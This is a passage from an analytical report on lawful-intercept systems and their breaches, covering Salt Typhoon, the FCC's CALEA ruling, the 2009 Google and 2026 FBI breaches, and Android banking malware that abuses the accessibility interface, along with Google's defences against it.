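The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had argued for years that nobody can build a back door that admits only the "good guys", and it took the *Journal*'s report as proof. It said the hack exploited systems that internet providers had built to give the police access to user data. It blamed "wrong-headed laws like CALEA" for those systems and called for encryption by default.

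EFF wrote within days of the first reports and partly hedged its claim, saying that hackers had "apparently" compromised the path. It also cited Greece, saying intruders had broken into the country's "lawful access" program, but the dates of the Greek decree show that no such program was in force at the time.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), another campaign group, went further. In March 2025 it wrote that the hack "was successful by exploiting" a system that CALEA required (EPIC, 2025). EPIC had less excuse, because the FBI had already said that the hackers had started outside that system at two victims.

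The evidence on how the hackers got in strongly supports the rival explanation that the carriers had neglected basic security. Cisco routers and Fortinet devices are ordinary network equipment, and carriers would need routers even if Congress had never passed a wiretap law. The carriers could have closed many of the entry points that the agencies describe by installing the available updates and changing the passwords.

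CALEA probably made the theft of surveillance information easier and more damaging. It may also have made the listening easier, but that depends on the unproven account of how the hackers listened. Without CALEA, the hackers could still have entered through the same routers, stolen the same call records and probably copied some traffic. The police would still have wanted wiretaps, as they did before 1994, and carriers would have kept some record of them. But the hackers might not have found a ready-made system for tapping any customer at every carrier, or an up-to-date set of wiretap orders stored with it.

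If CALEA had still applied but the carriers had been careful, most of the known routes would have been closed to the hackers. But a state intelligence service has time to look for others, and the agencies expect this group to adapt as its targets improve their defences. The intercept system would still have been there for anyone who got through. EFF's argument holds up here. Required access gave Salt Typhoon something valuable to look for once inside, though it was not how the group got into the two networks that the FBI described.

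The case also weakens one assumption on the other side of the debate. When Bellovin and colleagues opposed extending CALEA to internet telephony in 2006, they doubted that very small providers could protect an intercept system. But size alone did not protect the carriers that Salt Typhoon broke into, some of which were among the largest in the country and had far more money and staff for security.

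Both explanations lead to the same advice for users. At the December briefing, American officials recommended that government employees use encrypted services for calls and texts. EPIC called it unprecedented for the FBI to recommend end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which only the two people talking hold the keys. Such encryption, which CALEA permits, keeps the content from an intruder in either the wiretap system or a router. It would not have protected the call records, since a carrier has to know where to send a call.

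### The FCC's ruling and its withdrawal

In January 2025, the FCC ruled that Section 105 of CALEA obliges carriers to secure their whole networks. The ruling took effect immediately, according to Cybersecurity Dive. EPIC's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025) explains that the duty covered how carriers manage their networks as well as the equipment in them. The Commission also proposed rules that would have required a wide range of communications companies to write and carry out plans for managing cybersecurity and supply-chain risks.

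Communications Daily's *Major Industry Groups Seek Stay of Salt Typhoon Ruling* (2025) reported that three industry associations, CTIA, NCTA and USTelecom, asked the FCC in February to reconsider the ruling. Their chances had improved since January because Brendan Carr, who had opposed the ruling as a commissioner, was now the chairman. EPIC, which had blamed the CALEA system for the hack, filed an objection to the request. It defended a broad reading of CALEA as the remedy, arguing that Congress had not passed the law to give carriers an excuse for negligent security.

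The FCC voted two to one, along party lines, in November 2025 to withdraw the ruling and the proposed rules that accompanied it. According to TechSpot, Carr argued that Congress had meant CALEA to guarantee the police a working wiretap function, and that the earlier Commission had tried to turn it into a general cybersecurity law for entire networks, with vague and burdensome duties. In a statement quoted in PhoneArena's *AT&T, T-Mobile, and Verizon users will be uneasy*, he said that the ruling exceeded the agency's authority and was not "an effective or agile response" to the threat. He pointed to steps that carriers had taken after talks with the FCC.

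The FCC's *Order on Reconsideration*, in the draft that it published beforehand, also cites targeted rules and enforcement actions since January.

In a statement published with the FCC's decision, the dissenting commissioner replied that none of the measures on the majority's list, which included work on undersea cables and an internal group for discussing national security, would have prevented Salt Typhoon. The commissioner also pointed out that the majority accepted binding requirements in other areas, and called the decision "a hope and a dream" rather than a strategy.

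At the two companies that the FBI described, the hackers started elsewhere and reached the wiretap system later. The FCC now reads the carriers' duty as covering only their switching premises, so the duty would apply only at the end of an attack like this. The January ruling covered the whole route of such an attack, and the basic measures it named match the weaknesses that the agencies later listed.

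That is an argument for having such a duty somewhere in the law, but it does not show that Congress put one in Section 105 in 1994. It is also uncertain how much the duty would have achieved, since someone would have had to check the carriers' routers. The carriers already had to file security plans for their wiretap systems with the FCC, and hackers still got into several of those systems.

### A bill for voluntary standards

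In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, introduced the Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act. The bill avoids the question of what CALEA means. As Starks (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, a working group of carriers, suppliers, experts and government agencies would write best practices for the industry within 18 months of the bill's passage. The group would review them every two years and after major incidents. Carriers could ask independent assessors to certify that they meet the standards, but would not have to.

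The sponsors gave different reasons for the bill. Cruz presented it as an alternative to "rigid federal mandates that quickly become outdated". Warner called the intrusion the worst telecom hack in American history and the bill "a good start", which suggests he might accept something stronger. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*, notes that the bill came after the FCC's rollback. The bill would not restore the duty the Commission had withdrawn.

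Cruz has a point about speed, since detailed technical rules go out of date, but the failures in the public record are mostly old ones. Carriers already had written advice to install updates and replace factory passwords before 2024. A certificate could still help if large customers, such as government departments, refused to buy from carriers without one. Otherwise, the companies most likely to volunteer are those that already take security seriously. Even if Congress had passed the bill on the day it was introduced, the working group could have taken until March 2028 to finish the first version.

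### The report that CISA withheld

The government had an earlier warning about the security of American phone networks. In a 111-page report commissioned by CISA and finished in June 2022, independent experts concluded that the networks had "major structural vulnerabilities" and that attackers could readily compromise them from anywhere in the world. CISA kept the report from the public for more than four years. A Bloomberg investigation, published in Claims Journal as *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026), revealed its contents in November 2026.

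Much of the report concerns Signaling System 7 (SS7), an old set of rules that phone networks around the world use to exchange the information needed to connect calls and deliver texts. SS7 largely trusts any network connected to it. The report also covers Diameter, which does similar work in newer networks, according to EPIC.

Senator Ron Wyden had pressed CISA to publish its 2022 report on US telecom vulnerabilities since July of that year. In a 2025 speech, *Wyden Calls for Release of Unclassified Report on National Security Threats*, he complained that the agency was withholding the report even though it was not classified. CISA had let his staff read it at the agency's office in 2023 but refused to give Congress a copy. Wyden also held up the confirmation of the nominee for CISA director. Communications Daily's *CISA Plans to Release 2022 Report on US Telecom Vulnerabilities* (2025)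 reported that the agency then said it intended to release the report. In November 2025, Wyden and Warner were still writing to cabinet officials to ask for it, according to MeriTalk.

EPIC (2024) requested the report under the Freedom of Information Act in March 2024 and later obtained it through a lawsuit. CISA argued in court that the document was exempt from disclosure, then handed over a version with some passages blacked out. EPIC published that version on 19 November 2026.

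People involved disagree about why CISA held the report back. CISA said it had not adopted the recommendations because the report "makes technical claims without presenting the supporting information" needed to check them. Kevin Briggs, a former CISA official who helped to commission the report, told Bloomberg that his superiors had blocked publication because they feared that its criticism of the carriers and its call for more regulation would damage the agency's relationship with the industry. Both explanations could be true, but if CISA doubted the evidence, it could have published the report with its doubts attached or asked the experts for their data.

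CTIA, the mobile industry's association, said that the report contained nothing new about the security of American networks and that 4G and 5G networks do not use SS7. This is only a partial answer, because EPIC had pointed out in 2024 that phones on upgraded networks may still fall back on SS7 for calls and texts, and the report also covers Diameter, which newer networks use.

It is doubtful that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose mandatory standards and "prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks", as Wyden has claimed. Two former officials told Bloomberg that the hackers did not use SS7 to get into American networks, although one of them said that the group had used it for some early reconnaissance. The campaign was also under way before the experts had finished writing. The FBI has traced the telecom intrusions back to at least 2019, and the 2025 advisory traces the activity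 it covers to at least 2021. Publication might still have led carriers or Congress to examine the networks more closely and so expose the intruders sooner. The intrusions went on for at least two more years before American investigators began work on them in the late spring of 2024.

The report is better evidence about the carriers' security than about CALEA. SS7 exists to connect calls between networks and is separate from the wiretap function that CALEA requires. If foreign spies could abuse SS7 too, the wiretap function was one of several weak points in networks that the government had reason to think insecure.

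### Whether the intruders are gone

No American official has publicly confirmed that the carriers have removed Salt Typhoon from their networks. In December 2024 Jeff Greene of CISA said that "we cannot say with certainty that the adversary has been evicted", because investigators did not yet know how far the intrusions went. The companies that had worked with the government longest had made the most progress.

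By mid-2025 the FBI sounded more confident. Brett Leatherman, the head of its cyber division, described the hackers as "largely contained" and "dormant" in an interview for CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official*, which meant they were still in the networks. He said that the longer intruders stay in a network, the more ways they create to keep their access, and he warned that access gained for spying could later be used for sabotage. In February 2026 Nextgov/FCW wrote that the hackers' complete removal had not been confirmed, and in September Starks reported that federal officials still considered the group a threat.

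Removing the hackers is hard partly because the attempt can alert them. Vodafone's managers probably alerted the people behind the rogue software when they deleted it in 2005. The 2025 advisory warns carriers that a partial clean-up can have the same effect, and that the hackers sometimes break into mail servers and administrators' accounts to see whether anyone has noticed them. The agencies recommend finding every foothold first and then closing them all at once. In a large network with poor logs, a carrier may never be sure that it has found the last one.

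A congressional investigation in August 2026 found that three Chinese state-owned telecom companies still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States despite federal efforts to push them out. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that one of their networks appeared in the routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. This does not show that the company took part, because traffic can cross a network without its owner's help.

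A successful clean-up would come too late for the people whose data the group has already copied. Even if a carrier shut the group out of its wiretap system, the group would still know whose names were in the orders. Machtinger said that the Chinese government would presumably keep the stolen information "in perpetuity" and combine it with whatever else it steals.

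## Stolen records of surveillance: Google in 2009–2010 and the FBI in 2026

The Salt Typhoon hackers copied information about court orders along with much other data. In two other cases, at Google in 2009 and at the FBI in 2026, surveillance records were the most serious known or reported loss. Nobody has shown publicly that the intruders in either case switched on a wiretap or listened to a call.

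### The database at Google

In December 2009 Google discovered that hackers had broken into its corporate network. *A new approach to China* (2010), which Google published a month later, described a sophisticated attack "originating from China" and the theft of intellectual property. The company believed a main goal was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The hackers appeared to have reached only two accounts, where they saw details such as the creation date and subject lines but not the text of any email. Google did not mention surveillance records.

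More than three years later, current and former US officials gave the Washington Post a fuller account. Nakashima (2013) reported in *Chinese hackers who breached Google gained access to sensitive data* that Google's technicians, while responding to the attack, found the hackers had also got into a database with years of information on surveillance orders. The database covered thousands of orders from judges around the country that let investigators monitor suspects' email. The most sensitive were classified orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The hackers appear to have wanted to find out which Chinese agents in the United States were under surveillance.

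The former officials who described the breach spoke anonymously, and Google and the FBI declined to comment. Google had confirmed the break-in but not the loss of surveillance records. The officials' account is fairly credible because it includes events that many people in government would have known about, such as a briefing for President Obama and a months-long dispute between Google and the FBI. It is unclear how much the hackers learned from the database.

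The dispute was over technical logs and other information about the breach. An FBI supervisor travelled to Google's headquarters to investigate, but Google refused access because it had no guarantees about how far the investigation would reach. Google stored millions of people's email and had good reason to resist an open-ended search, but the FBI needed its help to find out who had read the bureau's secrets on Google's servers. Michael DuBose, a former head of the Justice Department's computer crime section, would not discuss the case but told the Post that lawful interception depends in large part on security standards in the private sector.

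The FBI's own assessment found no damage to national security. The bureau had checked, among other things, whether people under surveillance had switched to other means of communication. That check could miss damage, because a careful intelligence service might tell its agents to change nothing. One former official suggested that China could have used the information to feed American investigators falsehoods, which would work only if the agents kept using the accounts that the FBI was watching.

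### What the law required of Google

CALEA does not cover stored email, so this was not a CALEA wiretap interface. Google instead had to obey orders about particular users. In January 2021, for example, the Justice Department obtained a court order requiring Google to secretly hand over the email logs of four *New York Times* reporters, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The government later dropped the effort.

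A company that receives thousands of such orders needs some way to track them and supply the data, whether or not the law specifies how. Google presumably built its system to meet these legal demands, so it was a required access path in the broader sense, and repealing CALEA would not have removed it.

### The rumour about the way in

In January 2010 the magazine Computerworld quoted an anonymous source who said that the hackers had apparently reached a system that helped Google comply with search warrants. The source said that just before Christmas staff had realised that "this malware is accessing the internal intercept [systems]". SiliconANGLE's *Google vs China Update* (2010) reproduced the quotation. Many people came to believe that the hackers had entered Google through this system, a claim that goes back to this one source, although the source said only that the hackers had reached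 the system and not that they had used it to get in.

Others soon made the claim stronger. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, wrote that the attack had reportedly "exploited" the system, but added "if accurate". Bellovin (2010), in *Google, China, and Lawful Intercept*, also wrote "if this is true", and thought that it would then be the worst abuse of such a mechanism since Athens. Schneier, in *U.S. enables Chinese hacking of Google*, an essay for CNN, stated as fact that China's hackers had "subverted the access system". On 8 February, in *More Details on the Chinese Attack Against Google* (2010), he wrote that nobody had confirmed the rumour and that he now doubted it. Danny O'Brien, commenting under that post, pointed out that a system can be useful to intruders who are already inside even if they didn't get in through it.

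The officials who spoke to the Post in 2013 said the hackers got in a more ordinary way, by tricking an employee into clicking a link that downloaded malicious software. The hackers also got into other sensitive parts of the network. eWeek's *Google Password System Hit in Cyber-attack, Report Says* relayed a *New York Times* report that they had hit the system that handles users' logins.

In April 2013 David Aucsmith, a senior director at Microsoft, seemed to support the rumour when he told a conference that the attackers had been looking for accounts under lawful wiretap orders, "at least in our case". He soon took this back. According to iTnews' *Google hackers wanted intel on Chinese spook monitoring*, he explained that he should have said he was repeating what he had read, which was that investigators had traced the entry to a back door Google built for search warrants. He was therefore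 probably repeating the 2010 rumour, not confirming it. Microsoft also disputed that the campaign had compromised its servers. The Post printed his correction on 20 May, but Schwartz (2013), in *Google Aurora Hack Was Chinese Counterespionage Operation*, used the original remarks a day later without it.

There is also little sign that the hackers used Google's access system to read people's mail. If they had controlled a tool that could deliver any user's messages, they would probably have got more than subject lines from the activists' accounts. According to another comment under Schneier's post, the writer Julian Sanchez thought this odd limit hinted that they had used a tool for legal requests. The commenter replied that email systems often store headers separately from messages for ordinary technical reasons. Neither argument is conclusive, but Sanchez's depends on an assumption about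 Google's software that outsiders could not check.

### Why the names are enough

Aucsmith's reasoning was sound, though his evidence was poor. A foreign intelligence service that wants to know whether the Americans have discovered its agents can try to break into the FBI, which is presumably difficult, or into a company that receives the court orders. The service already knows its agents' phone numbers and email addresses, so it can search for them without having to identify the other surveillance targets.

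If an intelligence service finds one of its agents in the stolen records, it can warn the agent to destroy evidence or leave the country. It can also leave the agent in place and use the watched account to mislead investigators. If it finds none, it has some reason to think its agents are safe, although another agency may be watching them. Recordings would add little, because the service can ask its agents what they said.

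*Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) notes that a phone number may not identify its owner, but that someone with enough numbers can map relationships between people. With the FBI's records, a foreign intelligence service could see how far the FBI had traced a spy's contacts and which ones it had missed. John Fokker, a former Dutch police official who works for the security company Trellix, told Nextgov/FCW that such data could show a service whom to cut ties with or bring home.

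Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA and the CIA, told the Post that the best counterintelligence tool is penetrating the other side's intelligence service, and that hacking a surveillance database is one way to do it. He said he knew nothing about the Google case.

Leaking such a list also harms other people. A log of one suspect's calls contains the numbers of relatives, doctors and colleagues who are not suspects. People under investigation may also be innocent, and a foreign intelligence service could use its knowledge of the investigation to pressure them.

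### The breach of the FBI's network

The Digital Collection System Network, the FBI's side of electronic surveillance, is connected to the wiretaps and other collection tools that the bureau uses in criminal and national security cases, according to Greig in *FBI investigating ‘suspicious activities’ on agency network following February incident*. One of those tools, the pen register, logs the numbers that a phone line dials, while a trap-and-trace device logs the numbers that call it. Neither records what anyone says. Investigators call the data from these devices "returns".

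Journalists relying on unnamed sources identified the breached system as part of this network. Some specialist websites also named it as DCS-3000, or "Red Hook", but neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has confirmed this, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Cyberattack on FBI Systems Reveals Sensitive Surveillance Processes in Ongoing Investigations*.

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal entries in the system's logs. Sakellariadis reports in *FBI declares suspected Chinese hack of U.S. surveillance system* that the bureau first told Congress on 4 March. In that notice, quoted in an Associated Press report in Newsday, the FBI described the system as unclassified but said it held pen-register and trap-and-trace returns and personal information about people under FBI investigation. The bureau did not yet know how far the breach went.

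On 23 March senior Justice Department officials decided that the breach was a "major incident", according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2026). A 2014 law on federal computer security requires agencies to report such incidents to Congress. The category covers breaches likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security and those that expose a large amount of personal information. ComplexDiscovery's *FBI Classifies Suspected Chinese Breach of Wiretap Surveillance System as ‘Major Incident’* puts the threshold for personal information at 100,000 people. The decision shows that officials took the breach very seriously, but not that it caused any investigation to fail.

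The reports differ on what the intruders obtained. Two people familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that the FBI had found that surveillance targets' phone numbers were exposed. Bloomberg read the Justice Department's second notice and reported that the notice did not specify which data the intruders might have compromised. The system contained the numbers, but it is less certain that the intruders obtained them, though the two people may have had information that was not in the notice.

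Officials have said little about how the intruders got in. The first notice called their techniques sophisticated and said they included using the infrastructure of "a commercial Internet Service Provider vendor" to exploit the FBI's security controls. The bureau later confirmed that the access came "through a third party", but did not name the company or explain what it did for the FBI. If the provider supplied an office's ordinary internet connection, this was a familiar kind of attack through a supplier. If it delivered surveillance data, the intruders may have got in through the surveillance access path itself. No public evidence supports the second possibility over the first. Fox News (2026) reported that the affected systems were in the Virgin Islands, not at headquarters.

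Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System* quotes Damon Small, a director of the security company Xcape, who blamed the loss of experienced staff. The article says that just days before 28 February, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, dismissed almost two dozen employees, many of whom worked on cyber and counterintelligence cases. Those dismissals probably came after the FBI had noticed the intrusion. Earlier departures could have contributed, but Small offered no evidence that they did.

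### Suspicion of China

The FBI has confirmed the intrusion, that it came through a third party, and the decision to classify it as a "major incident", but neither its statements nor the two notices named a culprit. The *Wall Street Journal*, Politico and Fox News cited unnamed sources in reporting that China was suspected. Nextgov/FCW said it had not independently confirmed a definitive link.

Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, spoke of China's "continued targeting of U.S. government systems" in commenting on the breach. He presented no evidence, though he may have seen some that is not public. ComplexDiscovery wrote that the FBI had called the techniques consistent with Salt Typhoon's. This claim deserves little weight, because AP and Bloomberg, whose reporters saw the notices, report no such statement.

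Later events have added to the suspicion without settling the case. In August the FBI said that a Chinese hacking group had targeted the Justice Department and other agencies (ABC News, *FBI says Chinese hacking group targeted government agencies, hospitals and military*, 2026), but that does not establish that the group broke into this network. In November, news emerged of a breach at the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database that police across the country use to find wanted people, missing persons and stolen property. President Trump acknowledged the breach (DiMolfetta, *Trump acknowledges FBI crime database hack as scope remains unclear*, 2026), but Patel declined to give details (Starks, *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation*, 2026).

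By early December, some officials thought hackers tied to China had probably carried out the November breach with Artex, a tool that uses AI agents to automate attacks. That does not help explain the February breach. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Chinese engineer released Artex only in the summer of 2026, and the crime database is a separate system.

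### Protecting the receiving end

Most debate about required access concerns the companies that must provide it, and CALEA's safeguards bind the carriers, not the police who receive the surveillance results. Even if every carrier had secured its switches perfectly, the FBI's network would still have held those results.

Courts are also a weak point because they approve surveillance orders and keep files on them. Bloomberg's *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* describes intruders who got into the federal courts' system using stolen logins and a flaw in an outdated server. They searched specifically for sealed records, and investigators found evidence that a Russian state-backed group was responsible. Since courts normally seal surveillance applications, a spy who cannot get into the FBI or a phone company may find similar information in court files.

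The FBI's choice of an unclassified system is understandable for a single return, which may show only that one phone called another. But thousands of returns together show whom the bureau is watching, so the collection needs stronger protection than any single return does. The same applies to a company's archive of court orders.

Keeping fewer records would limit the damage from a theft. Google's database covered years of orders, and some of the investigations behind them had presumably ended. But prosecutors need the evidence for trials, and defence lawyers need to be able to challenge it. Auditors also need a reliable list of lawful taps to spot unlawful ones, as the Greek case showed. An agency can move closed cases to a separate archive and limit who may search the whole collection, but it still needs a current list of the people it is watching.

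## Android's accessibility interface and the malware that used it

The intruders in the wiretap cases had to break into a company or a government agency, but criminals who rob bank customers through their Android phones often only have to persuade them to change a setting. That setting lets an app use Android's accessibility interface, which exists so that disabled people can operate their phones with software such as screen readers, which read the display aloud.

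Software that uses the interface can read what other apps display and act within them. This makes the interface a closer parallel to an AI assistant that reads the screen and acts for its user than any wiretap is.

### How the interface works

*DVa* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a study of malware that uses the accessibility interface, describes the interface as an exception to Android's usual separation of apps. Once an app has registered as an accessibility service and the user has approved it, Android notifies the service whenever a notable event occurs on the screen, such as a window changing or the user pressing a button. Each notification includes a description of what is on the screen and how the parts relate to each other.

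A screen reader turns this description into speech. When a blind user wants to answer a message, the screen reader announces the reply button and then sends Android a command to press it. Accessibility services can also scroll, enter text, return to the home screen or lock the phone.

These powers are hard to narrow much without defeating their purpose. If a screen reader worked only in some apps, people who depend on it could not use the others. Someone who cannot touch the screen needs software that can press every button, including those that send money.

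### What the law requires

In the United States, the main rule is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which binds federal agencies, not phone makers. Technology that agencies buy, develop or use must meet the U.S. Access Board's *Revised 508 Standards and 255 Guidelines*. These require operating systems, including mobile ones, to provide "a documented set of accessibility services" so that apps can work with assistive technology. According to the preamble to the proposed rule, reproduced in Corada's *502.3 Accessibility Services (Section-by-Section Analysis)*, these services are usually programming interfaces.

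The standards require software to let assistive technology obtain the text on the screen, change any value that the user could change, and carry out the actions available on an object such as a button. The original standards of December 2000 already required software to give assistive technology information about what was on the screen. The revision of January 2017 added the explicit requirement to let it carry out actions.

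Section 508 has exceptions for national security systems, closed products such as information kiosks, and cases where compliance would be an undue burden. If no product on the market complies fully, a federal agency must buy the one that best meets the standards. Google could therefore sell Android phones that lack an accessibility interface without breaking Section 508, though it would risk losing federal sales. Section 255 of the Communications Act covers phones more generally, but the Access Board's guidelines under it apply only as far as FCC regulations require.

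The European Accessibility Act of 2019, whose duties began to apply in June 2025, reaches further because it covers smartphones and operating systems sold to ordinary consumers. The detailed requirements and tests are in a technical standard, EN 301 549, which is not itself a law but which manufacturers can use to show that they comply. According to the Digital Accessibility Centre's *How to use the EN 301 549 standard* (2025), the standard began as a tool for public purchasing and was later updated for a 2016 directive on public-sector websites and then for the Act. That work was still going on after the Act's duties began to apply, since ETSI's *Draft EN 301 549 V4.1.0* (2025) dates from November 2025.

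American law thus requires federal suppliers to provide an interface through which assistive technology can read and operate other software. Google designed Android's interface so that any app could use it for any purpose, which the law does not require. *Kindness is a Risky Business*, a 2019 study of the interface, found widespread misuse among apps and listed the lack of any restriction on purpose as the first of three basic design flaws.

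Google could have opened the interface only to tools it had checked, but it would then have had to decide whose software helps disabled people. The Access Board defines assistive technology broadly, as any product that people use to maintain or improve the abilities of someone with a disability, even if its maker designed it for something else. Strict checks would probably have excluded some of these products, along with small developers who could not afford a long review.

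### How banking malware came to depend on it

A trojan is malware that poses as something useful, such as a video player. This kind asks the user to switch on its accessibility service, usually for an invented reason. If the user agrees, the criminals can read what the user types, cover the bank's login page with a fake one, or operate the bank's app themselves. Any transfer they make in the app comes from the customer's usual phone. A one-time code sent by text may not stop them, because the malware can read that too.

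Xu and colleagues analysed 9,850 samples of such malware from late 2022. They took the samples from VirusTotal, a service that runs suspicious files through many antivirus programs, and installed each one on test phones. They could identify the targets of 4,291 samples, which together attacked 215 apps, 159 of them banking apps. About 70% of these samples also attacked authenticator apps, which generate login codes meant to protect an account even if a thief has the password.

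The researchers picked only samples that request the accessibility permission, so their figures do not show how much of all Android malware relies on it. An internal Google analysis from 2022 is more useful on that point. Its ranking of the main ways malware abuses Android, reproduced in *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024), places accessibility services second, after the loading of new code while an app is running.

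The sample set probably also contains some apps that misuse the interface but are not malware. Most of the samples without an identifiable target had lost contact with their control servers. The researchers checked ten of the others by hand, and six were general utilities, such as file managers, that misused the interface without attacking any particular app.

Apps that abuse the interface were still "a primary vector" for fraud and scams in October 2026, according to *6 ways Advanced Protection on Android keeps you safe* (Lee, 2026), written for Google. A week earlier, *RemControl Banking Trojan Gives Attackers Remote Control of Android* (Coker, 2026) had reported another newly discovered trojan that used the interface. Some malware now also uses AI. *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs* (Arntz, 2026), from the security company Malwarebytes, describes one example, RatHat,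 which can navigate an infected phone while it steals bank logins, authentication codes and screen-lock PINs.

In Taiwan, a police hotline received more than 100 reports between September and 21 November 2026 of money leaving bank accounts without the owners' knowledge. Losses came to over NT$17.42 million, more than half a million US dollars. Police examined some of the victims' phones and found a trojan that had come with a fake app for watching short dramas, according to *An Android trojan in fake short-drama apps and online banking theft* (2026). Police tied only some of the thefts to the trojan, so the total includes money it isn't known to have stolen.

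### Google's restrictions up to 2025

Google's controls begin in its app store, Google Play, where developers must declare why their app needs the interface. Only apps meant to support disabled people may call themselves accessibility tools. The rule lets Google reject apps that have no good reason to use the interface, but it allows other honest uses, for which it mostly adds paperwork. The password manager Bitwarden, for example, uses the interface to find the fields in a form, as heise online's *Android 17* notes.

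A dishonest developer can make a false declaration, and reviewers may see nothing wrong with the app. Xu and colleagues write that accessibility malware has got into Google Play, and that the most advanced kind downloads its attack code only after checking which apps are on the victim's phone.

The declarations have no effect on apps that people install from a website. Google therefore also blocked apps installed from outside its store from turning on accessibility services. The Hacker News' *Android 17 Advanced Protection Locks Accessibility Services to Verified Accessibility Tools* (2026) lists this block among several countermeasures. Users can lift it in the phone's settings, and older versions of Android do not have it. The Taiwanese trojan came from outside the official stores and still obtained the permission. The block also adds steps for people who get legitimate assistive software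 outside the store, and some may struggle to complete those steps without the software they are trying to install.

In 2025 Google added protections against criminals who coach their victims by phone. During a call, Android can now block the user from granting the accessibility permission, installing apps from outside the store, or disabling Google Play Protect, the built-in malware scanner. This prevents these steps while the caller's pressure is strongest, but the caller can still ask the victim to hang up and complete them afterwards. The same block might also affect a support worker who is talking a blind customer through setting up a new tool.

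These measures aim to stop malware from getting the permission. Xu and colleagues tested what malware can do once it has the permission, using 14 samples that showed 42 harmful behaviours on Android 9. On Android 13 they saw 28, only because four samples were incompatible with the newer version and failed to install. Play Protect initially stopped eight of the other ten. After the researchers made a trivial change to the files, all ten behaved as they had on Android 9.

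The researchers then added an experimental defence that limits where information from the interface can go. In this small test, it curbed the malware's ability to read more than its ability to act. It stopped the malware from recording the screen but only partly stopped it from moving through other apps, and 17 of the original 42 behaviours remained.

Google also lets app makers protect their own screens. A bank can mark an account number or a button as sensitive, and Android then withholds it from accessibility services that it does not trust. Genuine screen readers should still work, so disabled users should be little affected. But each app maker has to do the marking, and only two of the 11 leading authenticator apps that Xu and colleagues examined hid their login codes this way. In December 2025, *Enhancing Android security* (Manuel and Clifford, 2025) was still encouraging developers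 to adopt protections against malware that spies on their apps.

### Advanced Protection in 2026

Advanced Protection, introduced in 2025, is a single switch that turns on Android's strongest security settings. Google built it for people at particular risk, such as journalists and elected officials, and for anyone else who wants extra security.

In early 2026 a test version of Android tied the accessibility interface to this switch. When the mode was on, Android refused the permission to apps not classed as accessibility tools and revoked it from any that already had it. Users who left the mode off could still give the permission to any app, according to Android Authority's *Advanced Protection Mode can now prevent misuse of Accessibility Service API*. The restriction became part of Android 17. In October Lee described the permitted apps as "verified" accessibility tools, so a trojan should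 not be able to qualify just by labelling itself one.

In Advanced Protection mode, Android keeps the interface open to assistive technology, which is roughly what Section 508 requires of an operating system. Other apps that relied on the interface lose access to it. Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* mentions automation tools, customisation apps and launchers, which replace the phone's home screen. Lakshmanan (2026) reports in *Android 17 Blocks Non-Accessibility Apps from Accessibility API to Prevent Malware Abuse* that Google does not count password managers or assistants as accessibility tools either. A security-conscious person may therefore have to choose between Advanced Protection and some functions of a password manager.

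Lee says that the change preserves "vital assistive technology". That is plausible for screen readers and for the switches that some people with limited movement use instead of a touchscreen. It is less certain for disabled people who rely on an ordinary automation app to avoid repeated tapping, because they could lose the app when they turn the mode on. Google has given no figures on how many people this affects.

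The restriction doesn't protect people who leave the mode off, and many victims of bank fraud have probably never heard of it. In December Google let users pause the mode for three hours, after which it turns back on automatically, and let employers require it on the phones they manage, according to *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* (Lee and Farafonova, 2026). A criminal who can talk someone into granting the accessibility permission can perhaps talk them into a pause too, and three hours is long enough to empty an account. But users could already turn the mode off, and the pause makes them less likely to forget to turn it back on.

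Android 17 also has a measure for people who do not use the mode. Google announced in *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) that the system would monitor how apps behave and warn users about suspicious patterns, including abuse of the accessibility permission, with introduction planned for the second half of the year. This approach has the advantage of judging an app by what it does after it has the permission. It is too early to know how much malware it will catch, or how often it will falsely flag a tool that a disabled person needs.

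### What the user's consent achieved

Android has always asked the user before giving an app this access. This offers some protection, because malware has to persuade the user to agree before it can read other apps, and some people presumably refuse. Public evidence does not show how many. Xu and colleagues assumed that the user had already agreed, and the police mostly hear from people who lost money.

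When Android asks users whether to give an app accessibility access, the right answer depends on what the app's maker intends, which users cannot see. A warning that an app can read the screen and press buttons applies equally to a screen reader and a trojan. People who have just installed what they believe is a video player have only the app's explanation to go on.

Criminals can also ask for the permission repeatedly. The Taiwanese trojan showed its victims one tutorial screen after another until they turned the permission on. The user only has to agree once, because malware can then use the permission to protect itself. In the study by Xu and colleagues, 92% of the samples could prevent the user from withdrawing the permission, and about as many could prevent the user from uninstalling them. Consent is a poor safeguard when users cannot withdraw it, particularly if they discover the deception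 only after money has gone missing.

Refusing the permission is harder for disabled users, many of whom cannot use a phone without it. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* warns that malware poses a higher risk to people who already have accessibility services switched on. Android grants the permission to each app separately, so a trojan does not get a screen reader's access. Part of the risk may come from habit, since someone who has approved several of these services for good reasons is less likely to find another request strange.

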